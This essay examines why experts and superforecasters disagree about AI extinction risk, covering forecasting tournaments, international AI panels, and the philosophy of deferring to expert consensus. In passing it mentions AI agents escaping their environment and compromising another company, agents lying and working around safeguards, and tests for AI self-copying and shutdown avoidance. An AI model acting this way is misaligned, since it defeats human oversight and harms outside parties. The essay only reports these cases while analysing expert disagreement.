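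| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

After months of debate, the experts' median estimate of extinction risk was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by 2025, so their records give no reason to prefer either estimate.

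Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume AGI by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts by this measure, the median estimate for extinction was 0.24%, but that group had only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and have often discussed forecasts together. The score may therefore measure how well someone knows the other participants.

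The tournament did produce one agreement. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were domain experts worried about it, recommended by staff of the project's funder and by people in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with such risks.

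Sceptics of AI risk and people worried about it read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may have caused little of even this small change, since many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard.

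The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group will find that AI has developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that settling one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

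Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the result look a little worse than it is. A sceptic who starts at 0.12% could multiply that estimate by five, which is a large change of mind, and narrow the gap by only about half a point. Almost any large narrowing in points has to come from the worried group lowering its estimates. The result is still discouraging, because both groups could watch the same events until 2030 and remain nearly as far apart.

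Some of those events may come early. Sceptics in the project said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised another company. This is the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for, though it falls short of an AI that copies itself and resists shutdown. It would be well worth asking the same 22 people for new forecasts.

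The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group's median estimate was a 40% chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics' was 30%. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

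The groups may disagree about more than timing. The thousand-year question covers a much longer period, and it also counts outcomes that the question about 2100 left out. A sceptic could reach 30% by expecting AI to make people miserable in the year 2700, without thinking extinction at all likely. Asking about extinction alone over a thousand years would show how much of the convergence comes from the longer period.

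### What failure to converge shows

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot agree to disagree. Once each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. The forecasters knew one another's numbers and still disagreed widely, so they must have started from different assumptions, doubted one another's reasoning, or reasoned imperfectly themselves.

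Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of the first two. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often been fatal for others when they arrived, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. The sceptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Misunderstanding seems to have mattered less, because each group could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the point the worried group put first, that human survival requires many things to go right.

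Another reader went further, concluding that an argument is very unlikely to be good enough if it cannot persuade a group of able people chosen for their forecasting records. That depends on what the sceptics would have done if the argument were sound. Suppose they distrust all such arguments, and so would have kept their view 90% of the time if this one were sound and 98% of the time if it were not. Their refusal to change their minds is then only weak evidence against the argument, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Distrusting long arguments about the future may be an excellent policy, but the reactions of people who follow it reveal little about any particular argument. For a similar reason, the worried group's refusal to change its mind is also weak evidence.

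The organisers had also picked participants because they disagreed, and many of them had probably heard the main arguments before. They could get little new evidence from eight weeks of discussion, so we should not have expected their views to change much.

The most important implication for a layperson is that agreement within either group is much less reassuring than its members' qualifications suggest. The final medians differ by a factor of more than 160, so at least one group of informed, hard-working people is judging this question very badly. Trusting both groups equally doesn't produce a clear answer either. Someone who thinks each group is equally likely to have the right probability should average the two medians, which gives about 10%. Another common way to combine forecasts, taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 1.7%.

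The failure to converge is weak evidence that the two groups judged independently. If they had ended up near 1% after eight weeks of discussion, they might simply have split the difference. The participants evidently did not defer to their opponents, but they may well have deferred to their friends, since one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

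### Official panels on AI

Governments want to know what experts agree on without waiting for the two sides to persuade each other. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, began after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The writers decide what goes in the report. For an update the previous November, the panel gave only technical feedback (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

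This arrangement lets the report describe a dispute without resolving it. The UK government, which commissioned the interim version in 2024, said it highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". For a reader who wants to know where experts disagree, this is more useful than a statement that every member has to sign. But the advisers' participation does not show that 29 governments endorse the findings, and a few writers' judgement of what counts as a consensus is open to dispute.

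In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, to document scientific consensus and disagreements without prescribing policy. According to the United Nations (2026), its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and are due to publish their first full report in 2027. The UN's announcement does not explain how the members settled their differences, and outsiders would need to know that to judge how much their agreement is worth.

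Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Nearly any expert could accept that statement, even a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12%, so agreement on it would do little to show that the risk is high. Because Bengio holds both roles, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are also less independent of each other than their separate origins suggest.

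Bommasani (2025) says in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that neither body is really designed to bring experts to agreement, though he wrote before the UN panel existed and added a note that its function was still unclear. He thinks the safety report does an excellent job of gathering evidence and should stick to that, and he considers the international AI summits too political. He wants NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, to help experts reach agreement, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model.

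The IPCC's authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by giving reasons rather than by voting. If they can't agree, the report can set out rival interpretations. It expresses uncertainty in standard phrases tied to numerical ranges, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The IPCC also keeps comments from authors and reviewers who disagree.

When Bommasani wrote, NeurIPS had no process of this kind, and the paper proposed only pilots. One difficulty is that AI companies help fund the conference and employ many of the people who attend it. Bommasani acknowledges the risk and thinks NeurIPS could manage it much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, since a reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, while a large part of the field has an interest in AI policy. Machine learning researchers would also be speaking partly outside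 their expertise if they moved from discussing what is technically feasible to recommending what governments should do.

Several panels with different members, funders and chairs would give a layperson much better evidence than a single panel if they agreed, and a useful warning if they did not. Bommasani worries that parallel efforts to form a consensus would fragment the field, and that may be true for researchers who want to speak with one voice.

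### Whether a consensus could form in time

Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who studies AI risk, reckons in *Science and speculation* that a scientific consensus took about another eighty years. She compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours even when they are true. Science's strict rules make it slow, but they let people with very different starting assumptions accept the same result. She does not want to loosen the rules, because she thinks that would be more likely to bring vaccine bans than sensible AI regulation. But she also thinks the rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed" if AI moves faster than the evidence.

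METR had this problem when it tried to repeat its trial of AI programming tools with versions from late 2025. Some developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they did not want to risk having to do their normal tasks without AI, and this spoiled the experiment before METR could finish it.

Cotra nevertheless thinks a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards could form in time. People once debated whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and all three have since happened. Researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. With each new model, more researchers take catastrophic risks seriously, and much research remains to be done. Faster AI progress could also speed up agreement by producing in months the kind of experience that took decades with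 tobacco.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The questions that events have settled are about what people would do with AI and how it behaves, but the forecasters who argued for eight weeks disagreed about what such behaviour will lead to. They estimated that even a well-chosen test would leave most of that disagreement in place. If researchers rely on AI to speed up the science, their conclusions may also inherit errors that many models share, and a field that moves quickly has less time to find objections. Cotra accepts that the evidence will almost certainly be much weaker than the evidence on tobacco or climate change, and does not say how likely she thinks success is.

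Technical standards require less agreement than a forecast of extinction. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration wanted to know whether AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. They could jointly ask governments to require companies to test for this before releasing a model, even if one group expects a catastrophe and the other considers it very unlikely.

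## What consensus adds for someone who has read the arguments

Ten doctors who agree about a scan give the patient good evidence, but a radiologist who has studied the scan learns much less from their agreement. Someone who has spent months reading about advanced AI is somewhere between the patient and the radiologist. How much weight they should give to expert agreement depends on how well they have assessed the evidence behind it.

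### Screening off

Evidence *screens off* an opinion when, for someone who knows the evidence, learning the opinion does not change the probability of the claim. With T for the claim, E for the evidence and O for the opinion:

P(T | E, O) = P(T | E)

Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the idea with a garden sprinkler in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

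Yudkowsky thinks that true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and that experts who see those arguments come to believe the claims. An onlooker who knows only what the experts believe can infer that good arguments probably exist, but someone who has fully assessed the arguments doesn't need that inference. For example, people should trust a famous geologist's bare assertion about rocks far more than a delinquent teenager's. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, people should trust them almost equally.

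Expert consensus still adds some evidence for someone who has read the arguments, because readers can rarely assess them completely. A good expert is more likely to know of any evidence against the claim, which a reader won't find by checking the evidence the expert cites. Judging a step in an argument may also require intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore trust E. T. Jaynes, an authority on probability, slightly more than himself on that subject, although he has found a small algebra mistake in one of Jaynes's books.

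The example of the ten doctors shows that agreement adds less as a reader's own skill improves. Suppose again that the scan points to the right diagnosis 90% of the time and that each doctor independently reads it correctly 80% of the time. All ten diagnose disease, and the patient, who has also looked at the scan, thinks it shows disease too.

| How often the patient reads scans correctly | Likelihood ratio from the patient's own reading | What the ten doctors add |
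|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1 | 9.0 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 9 | 1 |

The two ratios always multiply to about 9, the ratio for the scan. Only a patient who reads scans perfectly can ignore the doctors. Readers of the AI literature can seldom assess the evidence that well, partly because some of it is secret. Someone who checked every published figure in METR's assessment of Anthropic would still have reason to consider METR's conclusion, because METR saw data that Anthropic redacted.

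### Replacing one's own reasons, or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they know what an expert believes. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that an authority's belief replaces a follower's other reasons and "is not simply added to them". She adapts this from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry. Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, that the follower's reason also does not depend on the content of the authority's belief. If the authority had believed something else, the follower would have had a reason to believe that instead.

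On Zagzebski's view, people should treat someone as an authority if they judge, after careful reflection, that believing that person is more likely to lead them to the truth than working things out themselves. She uses Raz's argument about track records to support replacing one's own reasons with the authority's belief. Suppose an expert is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and a layperson about 70%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the expert will be right on 27 of those. A layperson who always follows the expert is right 90% of the time, but one who overrules the expert in a random third of their disagreements is right about 83% of the time.

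The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a layperson who disagrees with an expert could suspend judgement, which at least avoids error. Zagzebski answers that experts can also say the evidence is inconclusive, and that laypeople do best to suspend judgement when the experts do.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that people should treat an expert's word as advice to weigh with everything else they know, rather than let it replace their other reasons. If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, a follower who has set aside all other reasons has no grounds for rejecting the claim. Such a follower also has no way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other.

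Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient could decide this only by comparing the advice with what they already know, which amounts to weighing one against the other.

Lackey also points out that always following the expert is less accurate than following the expert except when the claim is highly doubtful. Suppose the expert's answer seems absurd to the layperson in the earlier example on three questions in 100, and the layperson is right about two of them. Overruling the expert on those three raises the layperson's accuracy from 90% to 91%. If the layperson is right about only one of the three, accuracy falls to 89%.

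In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower kind of replacement. He agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's answer about the pills fails, because people can't use reasons they have set aside to overturn the judgement that replaced those reasons. But he thinks laypeople should set aside only evidence from within the expert's field, and only if they have no reason to think the expert has missed it. They can still use evidence from outside the field, including what other experts say.

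Weighing often leads to almost the same belief as replacement. Suppose the patient who reads scans correctly 70% of the time thinks this scan looks healthy, while all ten doctors see disease. Bayes' rule gives a ratio of almost exactly 9 in favour of disease, because ten doctors would almost never all misread the same scan. But if the patient has a second, equally accurate scan that the doctors have not seen, and it clearly looks healthy, the two scans cancel out. Like Lackey, Grundmann would let the patient use the second scan, so they disagree mainly about evidence the experts have already considered.

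### A layperson who finds a flaw

Grundmann imagines a beginner in logic who is sure that an argument is invalid. The instructor says it is valid but is in too much of a hurry to explain why. Grundmann thinks the student should accept this, however wrong it seems. That is reasonable, since beginners often make mistakes about elementary logic and instructors rarely do.

A flaw in a published argument at the edge of a field is a harder case. Suppose 5% of such arguments contain a serious flaw, and a reader thinks they have found one in 60% of the flawed arguments and 20% of the sound ones. When this reader thinks they have found a flaw, they are right only about 14% of the time. Someone who followed Zagzebski would set the objection aside and still put the chance of a flaw at 5%. Someone who weighed the objection would raise their estimate to about 14%, which is too low to reject the argument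 but high enough to justify asking an expert.

The expert's response can then be much better evidence than the reader's first impression. Suppose experts have a convincing answer to 90% of mistaken objections and 20% of correct ones. A convincing answer lowers the probability of a flaw from 14% to about 3%, and the lack of one raises it to about 56%. Lackey's view seems better here, because a reader who had set the objection aside would have had no reason to ask. But a reader who trusts the objection without asking will be wrong six times out of seven.

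A reader who finds a real flaw in one argument for a consensus has removed only one reason to believe it. Experts may have several others, so the reader should usually still think the consensus more likely to be true than if the experts had never agreed.

### Counting an argument twice

Grundmann's main reason for setting evidence aside is that the expert has already used it. Suppose a doctor hears a patient's cough and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%. If the patient then raises the estimate to 40% because of the cough, the patient has counted the cough twice.

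Readers can also make this mistake in the other direction, by finding an expert's argument persuasive and then becoming still more confident because the expert agrees with the conclusion. Suppose a reader starts at 20% and the argument has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability to 50%. If the expert believes the conclusion only because of this argument, the expert's agreement adds nothing for a reader who has fully assessed the argument. Counting the agreement as another likelihood ratio of 4 would wrongly raise the probability to 80%.

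The author's agreement adds something if the author has evidence that is not in the article, or has looked for objections the reader would not have thought of. Agreement from other experts who tried to refute the argument and failed also adds something, unlike agreement from followers who would have repeated whatever the author said.

An example from Lackey shows why it helps to ask experts for their reasons. Matilda, a cancer specialist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She has not seen his test results and is relying on a brief word from her colleague Nancy, who has seen them. Lackey thinks Matilda should not state the diagnosis outright as an expert, even if she knows it is true, because she can't answer questions about it. If the patient later heard the same diagnosis from Nancy and thought he had two medical opinions, he would be counting Nancy's judgement twice.

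Someone who has read an advocate's arguments may still be relying on trust in the advocate. The advocate chooses which arguments to present, and a reader who finds them convincing may be assuming that the advocate would have mentioned any good reply. A reader who has looked up the best replies has assessed much more of the evidence, and so has less need to know what the advocate believes.

### Courts that ask what the experts believe

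Lackey uses jurors as an example of people who weigh expert opinion, and remarks that jurors would be largely unnecessary if expert witnesses had authority over them. The law professor Edward Cheng thinks jurors are not competent to weigh it. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993, American judges have had to check that expert evidence is reliable before jurors hear it. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Cheng proposes scrapping that system.

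Each side in a lawsuit calls experts because the judge and jurors do not know the subject, but the judge and jurors must then choose between experts who contradict each other. Cheng argues that training cannot solve this problem, because the necessary expertise takes years to acquire. He cites experiments in which judges admitted expert evidence just as often when the study behind it was invalid as when it was valid. The stakes can be large, as when a jury awarded $2 billion over the claim that the weedkiller Roundup causes cancer.

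Under Cheng's rule, a court would ask whether the scientific community *believes* that a drug causes a disease, instead of asking whether it does. If the community believes it, the court would treat the matter as established. This is a sensible response to screening off, since jurors are usually close to the top row of the table, where agreement adds the most.

In a reply, *The Consensus Rule*, Evans (2022) agrees that courts should start from what an expert community believes, but he doubts that jurors can easily find this out. Scientists may agree that a chemical is correlated with a disease but not that it causes the disease, so whether there is a consensus depends on the wording of the question. Communities can also disagree with each other. Fingerprint examiners say their method is reliable, while many academic critics say nobody has established this. Evans expects that rival witnesses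 would simply argue about what experts believe, and that jurors would fall back on everyday ways of judging who seems honest.

Evans would have judges determine the consensus at a hearing before the trial. If it was strong, as he thinks it is about DNA identification, neither side could call witnesses to dispute it. If it was partial, as with fingerprints, the judge would describe the division to the jury. If no credible community had a consensus, as with the discredited practice of identifying people by "voiceprints", nobody could testify as an expert in that practice. Judges are laypeople too, but Evans expects them to improve by running many of these hearings. In *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* (2024), Evans, David Caudill and Harry Collins call Cheng's proposal one of the most constructive critiques of the current system.

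The hearing Evans proposes seems better than leaving the question to jurors, but he is probably too optimistic in thinking it would not need cross-examination. He reasons that any competent member of a community would report the same shared beliefs, but even an accurate report would not reveal why the members hold them. If bite-mark examiners agree that bite marks identify people, the only reason might be that doubters rarely join the field, just as they rarely join graphology. A court that relies on consensus instead of its own judgement about the science still has to judge whether the experts would have agreed even if they were wrong.

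### Whether to form one's own view of AI timelines

In 2026, people working on AI disagreed about whether they should each form their own view of when AGI or something similar would arrive. Those in favour of deferring pointed out that other people had spent thousands of hours on the question and had better information, so a newcomer's own estimate was unlikely to be more accurate.

People who favour forming your own view reply that the experts disagree, so anyone who defers must still decide whom to defer to. The choice has mattered recently, since superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. Todd formed his own view in March 2025, arguing that four sources of progress would all continue through 2028. Many people accused him of believing company hype. He says his forecasts were better than most but still underestimated the pace of progress. That is encouraging, but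 one forecaster's assessment of his own record is weak evidence that others would do as well.

Understanding the main arguments well enough to explain why the experts disagree is a more realistic aim than working out a forecast from nothing. It also makes it easier to choose between their views.

The dispute is partly about whether the goal is to make each person's beliefs more accurate or to improve the group's combined judgement, since deferring can help the first while harming the second. By Condorcet's theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all copy an expert who is right 75% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 75% of the time. People who work on AI share too much evidence for their majority to reach 98%, but copying still removes whatever independent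 information they have from the group's judgement.

Some people therefore argue that everyone should share the views they hold before taking other people's opinions into account, even if those views are less accurate on average. But someone choosing a career needs the most accurate belief available, and has little reason to ignore better-informed people for the sake of the group.

People can serve both goals by giving two forecasts. Someone might say, "My own estimate is 2038, but I plan for 2032 because I trust three forecasters who know more than I do." The two dates may be close together. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* accepts that experts have reached no consensus, but thinks deferring to them would not make the commenter's own forecast much later. An older post, *When reporting AI timelines*, recommends that people without time to form a view say whom they are deferring to, and how,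 instead of just giving a date. Anyone collecting forecasts could then count the original forecaster once and leave out the copies.
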